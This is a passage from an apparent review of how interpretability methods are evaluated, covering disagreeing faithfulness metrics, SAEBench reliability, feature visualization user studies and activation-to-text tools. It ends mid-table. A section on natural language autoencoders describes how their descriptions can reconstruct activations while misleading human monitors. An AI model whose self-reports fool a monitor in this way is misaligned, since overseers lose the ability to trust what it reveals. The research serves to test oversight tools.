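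Such conflicts also occur with real data. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared metrics for individual explanations on tabular classification problems and found that they disagreed. Metrics for explanations written in words can also conflict. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two pass-or-fail metrics disagreed on 48% of explanations for one question-answering dataset, averaged over four language models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

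### One name for an incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues explain why eight metrics share a name by rewriting them in a common form. Each metric specifies which altered inputs to try, which response counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. Some metrics favour an explanation if its scores track changes in the output, and others if altering the top-scoring features changes the output or keeping only those features preserves it.

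They conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that researchers haven't fully specified. An explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a list of important features could mean either that the output depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. The metric therefore has to fit how the explanation will be used.

American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, but the rules do not prescribe one method of selecting them. If a notice has room for two reasons, explanation A lists the missed payment and the inquiries. An applicant whose credit use was recorded wrongly would then not be prompted to check it, although correcting the error would lower the risk score by 4. Explanation B would list credit use. But B fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one leaves the penalty in place,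 so B gives both a score of zero.

The argument for a single requirement is somewhat weakened by how Shanklin and colleagues select metrics. They admit only those that compare the model's output on the real input with its output on altered copies, which guarantees part of the similarity they find. This excludes ROAR and any test of whether an explanation matches the network's internal steps. Their practical advice doesn't depend on that argument, because the loan example is enough to show that the choice of metric needs a reason.

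With so many metrics available, choosing one without explanation is hard to defend. In *Unifying VXAI*, a survey of automatic evaluation, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found more than 400 metrics in 362 sources and sorted them into 41 groups. They classified each group by the quality it targets, the type of explanation it suits and how far it intervenes in the data or model. Eighteen groups directly target fidelity, their term for faithfulness, and three more do so partly. The group for guided perturbation fidelity draws on 75 sources, and a separate group for retraining draws on ten.

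The scheme therefore shows both jingle, with 21 kinds of calculation aimed at one quality, and jangle, with dozens of variants of one calculation. But two metrics in the same group are not necessarily interchangeable. Dembinsky and colleagues group variants that differ only in their settings, and in the loan example changing one setting reversed the result.

### Psychometric tests of saliency metrics

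Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, were early in applying reliability tests from psychology to these metrics. They took one image classifier and scored four attribution methods on 10,000 small photographs, along with an edge detector that ignores the network. They treated each photograph as a rater who ranks the methods, and measured the raters' consistency with Krippendorff's alpha:

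α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means every photograph produces the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. The values ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

This inconsistency is not all noise in the sense of test theory, because a metric with a fixed filler gives the same score every time, and one method may really explain frogs better than ships. But a low alpha means that the methods' average scores poorly predict which one explains a particular photograph better.

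Disagreement between the metrics is a more serious problem. Deletion scores and single-feature faithfulness correlation scores had a correlation of only 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. Tomsett and colleagues also ran deletion in reverse, removing the lowest-scoring pixels first, so that a small drop in the classifier's output counted as faithful. When they replaced the removed pixels with the average colour, gradient times input ranked first in the usual order but last in reverse, while the edge detector was among the best in reverse. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing these with an average colour removes little that the classifier needs. A method can therefore do well on this metric without using any information about the network.

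The scores from the two orders correlated positively across photographs, at up to 0.77 for one method. These appear to be raw scores, in which case a good map should score high in one order and low in the other, so the positive correlation is not a sign of agreement. It probably arises because some photographs are easy to misclassify whichever pixels are missing, and both metrics partly measure that.

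### LATEC

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, studied the problem on a much larger scale with a benchmark called LATEC. It applies 17 methods to images, three-dimensional volumes and point clouds, with three datasets and three network designs for each. Of its 20 metrics, 11 grade faithfulness, six grade robustness to small changes and three grade complexity, meaning how concise an explanation is. Some methods work only with certain networks, which leaves 7,560 combinations, each scored on 50 inputs.

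Raw scores from different metrics are not comparable, so the team ranked the methods separately under each metric. The table shows some of the faithfulness ranks for images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. LRP attention uses relevance propagation to filter a transformer's attention weights.

| Metric | Occlusion | LRP | LRP attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 2 | 12 | 16 |
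| Pixel flipping | 16 | 14 | 1 |
| Region perturbation | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Deletion | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| Sufficiency | 10 | 1 | 17 |

A researcher could report any of these three methods as one of the best or one of the worst by choosing the metric. The team also tested whether each method's ranks varied significantly less than random ranks. On images, averaged over all three criteria, they did so in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a type of class activation map). For KernelSHAP and two other SHAP methods, they did so in a large majority of cases.

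Metrics with similar calculations tended to agree. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion, which all change pixels step by step, correlated positively with one another. Metrics designed to correct faults in these, or in faithfulness correlation, correlated negatively with the originals. Metrics with the same name can also measure different things. In LATEC, "sufficiency" measures whether inputs with similar explanations receive the same prediction. In Shanklin and colleagues' comparison of eight metrics, it measures how much of the output remains when only the top features are kept.

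Klein and colleagues recommend using many varied metrics and reporting the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks. They suggest Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many references, as a first choice because it ranked consistently well for faithfulness and robustness. Reporting the standard deviation is the most useful part of this advice because it shows how much a method's rank depends on the metric. The mean rank is harder to interpret, for the same reasons as an average over attribution methods with different estimands. On volume data, three faithfulness metrics produced the same ranking of all 17 methods, and it nearly matched the order in which the paper lists them, which suggests that many scores were tied.

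Agreement among LATEC's metrics can also mislead. The three complexity metrics rarely disagreed, but they rated class activation maps as complex, even though these maps usually show one compact patch. All three treat each pixel separately, so they give better scores to maps with few highlighted pixels, even when those pixels are scattered. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked near the bottom for faithfulness on images, but under the published settings each method scores roughly 200 regions using only ten altered copies of each image, so their low ranks may largely reflect sampling noise.

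### The SAEBench audit

Researchers who design sparse autoencoders rely on a set of metrics called SAEBench to decide whether a new design is an improvement. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its evaluations, some at several settings, with three tests:

- running each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds
- scoring SAEs trained on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, and comparing the scores with how well each SAE had recovered those features
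- scoring SAEs repeatedly during training, to see whether scores rise and whether they separate one design from another

Two evaluations failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It then deletes the SAE items that matter most to one probe and checks whether that probe loses more accuracy than the others. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on deliberately biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male. It then deletes the items most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

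With 500 items deleted, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On the artificial data with ten items deleted, TPP correlated at −0.03 with how well the SAEs matched the true features. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten items deleted but −0.64 with 500. Even with ten deleted, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, made from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

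The first test gives the smallest difference between two SAEs that we can detect with a single run of each. When the standard deviation s is estimated from five runs, this difference is about 3.93s at 95% confidence.

| Evaluation | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, classifying text from five SAE items | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated descriptions of items | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
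| RAVEL, changing one fact about an entity | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 items deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 items deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. A metric's reliability depends on how much SAEs differ as well as on its noise on a single SAE, so Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants better than chance. Four of these measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations, two are versions of sae-probes and one is part of RAVEL. For nine others, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a developer who used only one seed would get a clear ranking that mostly reflected that seed.

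Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable and attributes this partly to its use of 113 datasets, compared with five in the original version. This fits the Spearman–Brown formula, under which longer tests are more reliable. The audit's training test used only one language model, and Chanin could not check automated descriptions or RAVEL against known features because they need real text or a real model. The case against SCR and TPP is still strong, because a usable quality score should not fall as an SAE is trained or rank a perfect dictionary below imperfect ones.

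### Questionnaires for users

Researchers who ask people to grade explanations often use separate scales for qualities such as trust and satisfaction. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, 2026) tested six such scales in a study of fake product reviews. For each of six reviews, 166 people compared a written explanation of a classifier's verdict with one that highlighted words. They rated which was better on understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load (the mental effort required).

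All six scales passed the convergent tests. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers to a scale's questions are with each other, was between 0.71 and 0.88. Each scale accounted for at least 59% of the variance in the answers to its questions, above the usual minimum of 50%.

Five of the six scales failed the discriminant tests. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99 after allowing for measurement error, so they shared about 98% of their variance. Satisfaction explained only 75% of the variance in its own questions. The heterotrait-monotrait ratios among the five scales ran from 0.88 to 0.99. Cognitive load, the only scale that passed, had ratios of 0.21 to 0.36 with the others.

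The team kept all six scales in its analysis because they had acceptable reliability and convergent validity, and because earlier research treats the qualities as conceptually distinct and useful for design. Reliability and convergent validity don't show that the scales measure different things, since five copies of the same questionnaire would also be reliable and agree with one another. The earlier research is a reason to try to measure trust and satisfaction separately, but it is not evidence that these questions did so. A designer who read that written explanations improved trust, satisfaction and understandability could mistake one general preference for three separate findings.

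Naveed and colleagues argue more convincingly that the overlap doesn't change their main result. People clearly preferred the written explanations, and this preference would also appear in a single overall score. Naveed and colleagues also call any ranking of the six qualities provisional.

The design may have caused some of the overlap. Everyone compared the same two formats, so someone who strongly preferred one could favour it on every question. The scales might separate in a study that included, say, a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict, which people might find easy to understand but should not trust. Cognitive load may also look more distinct than it is, because it was the only reverse-scored scale, and people can answer reversed questions differently whatever the topic. Until a study separates the five overlapping scales, they are best reported as one measure of approval.

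### Choosing a method by a metric that shares its assumptions

A metric cannot justify a method if both depend on the same disputed choice. Region perturbation grades explanations by covering patches of an image and measuring how much the output falls, and occlusion produces explanations the same way. In LATEC, occlusion ranked third under region perturbation but fifteenth and sixteenth under two metrics that remove individual pixels. Klein and colleagues found that region perturbation favoured occlusion even when the patches differed in size. Explanation B's perfect correlation in the loan example is circular in the same way, because the metric compared B's scores with the numbers used to define them.

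The overlap between a method and the metric used to grade it can be harder to see. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons in refusal letters by their Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of reasons, this procedure always selects the list that scores highest on one variant of faithfulness correlation. That variant weights the sets of replaced features by a formula from Shapley's rule. The lists' top scores on this metric would therefore give a lender no evidence for adopting the procedure, since no other list of the same length could have scored higher.

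A metric can safely share a method's assumptions when it only checks a calculation. If the bank has already decided to report Shapley values relative to the average applicant, a metric built on the same rule can show whether 1,000 samples are enough to estimate them, but not whether the bank should have chosen Shapley values or used the average applicant as the reference.

Tests with known answers can also be partly circular. The artificial activations in Chanin's audit are sums of a few fixed directions, which is the structure SAEs assume. These conditions favour SAEs, which makes a metric's failure there more serious, but a metric that passes may still be unreliable for a language model whose activations have some other structure.

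## Comparing images and verbal descriptions of what a unit detects

Faithfulness metrics need numerical scores, but feature visualizations are pictures. Correlating their pixels would only measure how alike they look. Two pictures of dogs can differ in almost every pixel and still give a viewer the same idea of what a unit responds to. Researchers therefore compare visualizations by testing how well people who see them can predict the unit's behaviour. The same kind of test works for verbal descriptions.

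### Activation maximization

Most synthesized visualizations come from activation maximization. The method starts with an image of random noise and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's activation. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. Formally, it searches for the image x that maximizes

a(x) − λR(x)

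where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty called a regularizer, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

The choice of a(x) determines what the picture shows. For a single neuron in a convolutional network, a(x) is the activation at one position in the image. Summing the activations over all positions gives a picture for a whole channel, and summing over all channels as well gives one for a layer (*Human-aligned Deep Learning*, 2025). Using a class score gives a prototype of that class, such as a typical banana.

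Without a regularizer, the resulting image usually looks like noise to a person. Some researchers shift or rotate the image slightly during the search, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Others penalize images that look unnatural, or generate several images at once and penalize similarity between them.

A regularizer can also change what a viewer concludes about the unit. Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right, where 0 is medium grey, positive values are brighter and negative values are darker. The unit's activation is 3x₁ − x₂, so it increases as the left pixel gets brighter and the right one gets darker.

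| Penalty | Best image | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Half the sum of the squared pixel values | (3, −1) | A bright pixel next to a dark one |
| The same, plus the squared difference between the pixels | (1.4, 0.6) | Two bright pixels, the left one brighter |

The extra penalty favours smooth images, as many regularizers do. A bright right pixel lowers the activation, but a viewer of the smooth image would probably conclude the opposite. Both pictures come from the same search on the same unit, with one penalty changed. If two papers published them under different method names, readers might think that the methods had found different properties of the unit.

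These settings complicate comparisons between networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, point out that researchers had mostly tuned them for one image classifier, GoogLeNet. To compare nine classifiers, they adjusted the length of the search and the strength of the diversity penalty for each one, so that the images activated units about as strongly in every network. This does not guarantee that the images are equally easy to understand.

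### Natural images as an alternative

The simplest alternative is to search a dataset for the images that activate the unit most. This requires no regularizer, and the images are easy to recognize. But features often occur together in photographs. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will also show dogs' faces, and a viewer cannot easily tell which of the two activates the unit. Supporters of synthesized images argue that optimization isolates the feature that causes the activation.

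Optimization can also produce images unlike anything the network normally receives. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used a model that predicts brain responses and optimized an image to maximize the predicted response of a region that responds to faces. The predicted response to this image was about four times as strong as the response to a photograph of a face. Such an extreme image may be weak evidence of how a unit responds to ordinary inputs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos and colleagues) showed more generally that feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be reliable and can mislead.

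Synthesized and natural images usually show only what activates a unit most, so both may omit a pattern that produces, for example, 70% of the maximum activation.

### Turning pictures into scores

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used a forced-choice experiment to measure how well reference images help people predict a channel's activation. Participants saw images that activated a GoogLeNet channel very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs they thought would activate the channel more. Guessing would be right half the time.

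Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesized reference images and in 92% with natural ones, which the team had included only as a baseline. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with natural images. Specialists did no better than lay people, and natural images were also more helpful for channels that the team had picked for their clear synthesized images. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthesized images and 73% for natural ones.

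The design may favour natural images, because participants had to match them to other photographs. A participant could succeed by noticing that two photographs look alike without understanding why the channel responds. Testing on photographs is still reasonable, since people usually want to know how a network treats real inputs.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a task in which this kind of matching was less useful. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, and covered a different part of each with a grey or coloured square. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Choosing correctly requires some idea of which part of the photograph matters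 to the channel, so the task should suit synthesized images if they isolate what causes the activation.

Each of five groups contained 50 people and saw different reference images.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthesized | 67% |
| Nine natural, a mixture of both, or natural images blurred outside one patch | 66 to 67% |

People did better than chance even without reference images, because a square that hides the main object usually matters more than one that hides the sky. Always choosing the copy with the main object visible gave the right answer about 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the participants, so carelessness does not explain the low accuracy.

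### Do synthesized images add anything?

Psychologists call how much a measure improves a prediction beyond the information already available its incremental validity. In the occlusion experiment, synthesized images improved accuracy by 7 points compared with no reference images, but they did no better than natural ones. Anyone with the dataset can find natural examples, so the decision whether to synthesize more images depends on the comparison with natural ones.

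The group that saw five natural and four synthesized images provides the most direct test of whether the two kinds contain complementary information. Its accuracy was about the same as with nine natural images, although the mixture should have helped if they did. Each group's margin of error was three to five points, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement. Adding four synthesized images to the original nine, instead of replacing four of them, would be a purer test of incremental validity.

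In the original task, natural images also helped more than synthesized ones for networks other than GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine classifiers, and natural images were more helpful in every classifier. Synthesized images worked better for a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs than for the ordinary version, but still much less well than natural images. Accuracy with natural images was about 80%, though it dropped sharply when the photographs to be judged activated the unit less extremely.

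This study also bears on convergent validity. If both kinds of image measured how understandable a unit is, people should mostly understand the same units from each. The two sets of scores were moderately correlated in a few classifiers but showed no general trend. Noise could explain some of the disagreement, since each unit's score came from about 30 answers, and a score of 80% therefore has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Still, results from one kind of image are not enough to call a unit "uninterpretable".

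Most of these results concern one family of synthesized images, and other families may do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested 174 people on the occlusion task and found that their accuracy depended on both the visualization and the network. *VITAL* (2025) introduces a method meant to produce more understandable images and includes a user study with the same task. A new method that outperforms older synthesized images would be progress, but it must also outperform natural examples to have incremental validity.

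### A baseline that depends on the network

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can answer correctly in the original forced-choice task by recognizing what a unit does not respond to. For example, if all the weakly activating images show corn, a participant can reject the photograph of corn without learning anything about what the unit detects.

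To measure this, the team replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which should reveal almost nothing. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. In the earlier study, ResNet-50 had seemed more interpretable, with 83% correct against 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the baselines reverses that order, leaving a gain of 23.0 points for ResNet-50 and 26.4 for ViT-B/32.

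This affects any claim that one network is more interpretable than another. It doesn't overturn the comparison between synthesized and natural images, because both used the same units and task. The uninformative images serve the same purpose as an untrained network in tests of saliency maps.

### What "where" and "what" should agree on

An attribution ("where") and a visualization ("what") of the same unit should agree. Suppose a visualization of a unit in the bank's network shows balances falling month after month. For an applicant who strongly activates this unit, an attribution of the unit's activation should highlight the months when the balance fell. If it highlights income instead, one of the explanations may be wrong, or the unit may respond to several patterns, of which the visualization shows only one.

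An attribution of the loan score does not have to highlight the same months as the unit's visualization, because later layers may not use the unit's output, or other units may cancel its effect. Unlike the visualization, the attribution should also change from one applicant to another. Correlating the two would therefore be a poor test of either method.

Colin and colleagues tested people's understanding of both aspects. They showed participants a synthesized image, nine natural images and heatmaps of where an SAE feature was active. In one task, people clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words, and a separate model measured how well the description matched the natural images. Participants could not answer either task by eliminating a wrong option.

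The average scores of six vision transformers on the two tasks correlated at 0.84. With only six networks, the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.98, so this is weak evidence that knowing "where" and knowing "what" are nearly the same ability. Both tasks also used the same pictures and the same attribution method, which could have raised the correlation. The result doesn't show whether the features that people locate easily within one network are also the ones they describe well.

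Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. It was highest for the network DINOv2, which ranked last both for locating features and for agreement between people's descriptions. A picture can evidently make people feel that they understand a feature when they don't.

### Automatic labels

Researchers often replace pictures with short verbal labels, particularly for language models, whose inputs are text. A person or a language model reads the passages that activate a unit most and describes what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI first automated this labeling in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2, and that others later applied it to SAE items. Researchers grade a label by using it to predict how active the unit will be on other passages and comparing the predictions with the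 real activations.

This test resembles the forced-choice experiment, and labels have the same weakness as natural images. Suppose the bank's data include very few applicants whose balances fell but were still high at the end of the period. The labels "falling balances" and "low final balance" would predict a unit's activations about equally well. Šekrst and Geld note that the 2023 work acknowledged this problem, and that a successful label may fail when the data change. The bank could separate the two labels by constructing applicants with large but falling balances.

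A label needs the same comparisons as a picture. Swapping labels between units at random would show how well an irrelevant label scores. Giving the language model the most activating examples with and without the label would show whether the label adds anything beyond the examples.

### Tools that translate activations into text

A label describes one unit across many inputs, whereas several newer tools describe a language model's activations on a single input. Some of these tools do nearly the same thing under different names.

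| Tool | Input | Training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One activation | None | A list of likely next words |
| Patchscopes | One activation and a prompt | None when a model reads its own activations | A completion of the prompt |
| LatentQA | Activations from one layer and a question | Questions about instructions given to the model | An answer |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations and a question | The same questions, plus yes/no questions and predicting nearby text | An answer |
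| Natural language autoencoder (NLA) | Usually one activation | Rebuilding the activation from the text | A description |

LatentQA and activation oracles differ mostly in name. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) describes LatentQA as the task of answering questions about activations, and uses "activation oracle" for a model trained to do it. The paper's contribution is a larger and more varied training set of about a million examples. It also describes Patchscopes as an untrained oracle. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) treats the logit lens as a special case of Patchscopes.

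An NLA differs more. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description. The second predicts the activation from the description alone. After initial training on summaries written by Claude, the first copy is rewarded when the reconstruction is accurate.

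If an auditor asks an oracle whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the question suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change an oracle's accuracy by about 10%. An NLA needs no question, so a mention of Russian in its description is stronger evidence, but it may never mention the property that the auditor wants to know about.

Methods with similar names can also differ. Chalnev independently developed "Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles", which are much like NLAs and are trained differently from other oracles. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes "natural language transcoders", which describe the change between two layers instead of the activation at one. A fact that the model already represented before those layers should appear in an NLA's description, but it need not appear in a transcoder's.

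### Identifying an activation without describing it

NLA developers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report values of 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. But Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction proves only that the text identifies the activation. A passport number identifies a person without describing them, and a false description can likewise identify an activation if the second copy has learned to match the two.

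Denamganaï (2026) proves a version of this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose an NLA swapped the words "rising" and "falling" in every description, and its second copy swapped them back before reconstructing the activation. The reconstruction score would stay the same, but a reader would believe the opposite of the truth.

An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that this problem occurs in practice. One NLA for the language model Qwen2.5-7B started from ordinary summaries and another from deliberately false ones. After training, they explained 70% and 68% of the variance, but a Claude model judged only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims and 0.7% of the second's to be plausible. Most of the false summaries still quoted the last words of the input correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. These NLAs were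 small, and those for Claude make more accurate claims, especially about general themes.

Some evidence also links the text to the model's behavior. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", its NLA's description mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then completed the rhyme according to the edit about half the time. This supports the description's general theme but does not verify its many other claims.

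Denamganaï used a forced choice with text to test whether readers could tell true claims from false ones. For each of about 90 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and a similar number with Gemma-3-12B, a language model wrote a true account and several alternatives with one or two false details. Another language model read the NLA's description and ranked the accounts. The score is the reader's improvement over a baseline with shuffled descriptions, as a share of the improvement a perfect ranking would give. If the baseline were 0.5, the reader reached 0.6 and a perfect ranking were 1, the score would be 20%.

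Readers given the NLA's text scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92 to 100% for readers given the conversation itself. Those given the NLA's text were much better at identifying which conversation a description came from. Readers scored 19% with an activation oracle's answer instead of the description, and at most 7% with the logit lens. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the oracle, because it received one generic request instead of a question about the disputed details.

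### What the text adds to the input

Incremental validity matters for these tools too, since an auditor can usually read the model's input. Li and colleagues tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. They gave the tools activations from a model that had read the country's name, and gave a baseline model the name and the question as text. For a Llama model, the baseline and a LatentQA reader each answered 64% correctly, and Patchscopes answered 38%. For a Ministral model, the baseline answered 68% correctly, LatentQA 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

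This leaves open whether the readers used information from the model, because the questions could not test that. The team therefore trained models on facts about invented people. When only the model under study had been trained on these facts, neither tool recovered any of the most fanciful ones. When only the reader had been trained on them, LatentQA still gave the "correct" answer in 12 to 45% of cases, depending on the type of fact. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each type had at most ten possible answers, but a faithful translation would not have contained the facts.

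Results are better in some other settings. Karvonen and colleagues applied an oracle to models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The word did not appear in the input. The oracle named it in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

The usefulness of a description also depends on who reads it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the document. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the document, did much better than Qwen did with either. The descriptions therefore revealed something that Qwen could not report, but an auditor with a stronger model would have needed them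 less.

The most useful descriptions would state facts that readers couldn't find in the input, such as whether a hint caused the model's answer. NLAs have done poorly at this so far. Bazzani and Mossing found that neither longer training nor changes to the method improved their NLAs on such a task, and they suggest that the activations may contain little of this information. Denamganaï's results point to a different cause, at least in the two models tested. A linear probe detected the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

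## Judging methods by what they let people find, predict or change

The tests of NLA descriptions used external criteria, meaning outcomes outside the method, such as whether a reader could work out a blogger's age. Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability research to rely more on such criteria, by making claims that could turn out false and by improving results in practical applications.

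External criteria also help to decide whether two methods are interchangeable. *Extrinsic Convergent Validity Evidence to Prevent Jingle and Jangle Fallacies* (Gonzalez, MacKinnon and Muniz, 2021) uses the term extrinsic convergent validity for evidence that two measures correlate about equally with the same external criteria. Its examples are questionnaires on self-control and grit, and seven measures of how connected people feel to nature. For the bank, the measures could be two methods' scores for income, and the criterion could be how much a $5,000 pay rise increases each applicant's loan score.

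### Why a high correlation between methods is not enough

If the two methods' scores correlate at 0.9 and the first method's scores correlate at 0.5 with the criterion, the second method's correlation with the criterion can be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83.

To see why, rescale the two methods' scores, M₁ and M₂, and the criterion, Y, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. M₂ and Y can then be split into a part that M₁ predicts and a remainder:

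M₂ = 0.9 M₁ + 0.44 U

Y = 0.5 M₁ + 0.87 V

U and V are unrelated to M₁ and also have a standard deviation of 1. The weights 0.44 and 0.87 are √(1 − 0.9²) and √(1 − 0.5²), which keep the total variances at 1. The correlation between M₂ and Y is therefore

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.87 × c = 0.45 + 0.38c

where c is the correlation between U and V. Nothing in the first two correlations restricts c, so it can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, which gives the bounds of 0.07 and 0.83.

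García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, reaches the same bounds from a condition that any three correlations must meet:

1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂ > 0

If two methods have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the criterion and r₁₂ with each other, then r₂ must lie between the limits r₁₂r₁ ± √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₁²)).

The upper limit applies if the 19% of M₂'s variance that M₁ does not share accounts for everything in the criterion that M₁ does not explain. If that 19% is only noise, c is 0 and M₂'s correlation with the criterion is 0.45. Even when the two methods correlate at 0.99, M₂'s correlation with the criterion can be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.62.

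A researcher therefore has to measure both correlations with the criterion and test the difference between them. According to García‐Pérez, psychologists usually test each correlation against zero instead and compare the results, which can mislead. With 120 people, a correlation of 0.180 is statistically significant and one of 0.179 is not, although the two are practically the same.

The direct test can require a lot of data. *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline* (Blötner, 2025) gives an example in which two measures correlate with a criterion at 0.10 and 0.20 and with each other at 0.40. A sample of 500 is too small to detect the difference with the usual 80% probability, while 950 is enough. Small samples can make different measures look interchangeable. With 100 people, even correlations of 0.10 and 0.30 don't differ significantly (p = 0.06).

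Blötner recommends deciding in advance how large a difference would matter, and including criteria on which the two constructs should differ as well as ones on which they should agree. If any reasonable method would predict every criterion, even quite different methods will look alike. *Welcome to the jangle (fallacy)* combines several kinds of evidence in this way to compare questionnaires on statistics anxiety and mathematics anxiety. Based on correlations of 0.68 to 0.85, factor analyses and an experimental test of what the questionnaires predict, it concludes that they largely overlap.

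Interpretability researchers can choose among several kinds of criteria, which support different conclusions.

| Criterion | What success supports |
|---|---|
| People find a fault that a researcher planted | The method can reveal faults of that kind |
| People predict the model's outputs on new inputs | The method teaches people something true about the model's behaviour |
| An explanation matches a mechanism that a researcher built | The explanation describes the internal steps of that system |
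| Changing a unit changes the output as its label implies | The unit affects the behaviour that the label names |

### Finding a planted bias and predicting a classifier

The bank could plant a fault by training a copy of its network on altered records in which every applicant with a certain March balance had defaulted. It could then test which methods lead an auditor to the March balance. Because the bank planted the fault, it would know whether the auditor's conclusion was right.

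*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 1,150 people, of whom 723 passed the screening. The study included a classifier with a planted fault. Colin and colleagues trained it to tell huskies from wolves on biased photographs, so that it relied on snow or grass in the background instead of the animal. They tested whether people could predict what the classifier would do, whereas earlier research with LIME had asked people whether they trusted such a classifier.

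Participants saw five photographs, each with the classifier's decision and a heatmap. They then predicted its decisions on seven new photographs, which had no heatmaps so that people couldn't read the answers off them. They repeated this procedure twice with other photographs. One comparison group never saw heatmaps. Another saw heatmaps from a program that doesn't use the classifier, to control for the possibility that any heatmap makes people pay more attention.

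The team used two other tasks. In one, a classifier distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, relying on details such as veins that most people would not notice. In the other, a standard image classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and it had misclassified half of the fox photographs used. The table shows people's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without heatmaps, combined over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

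| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
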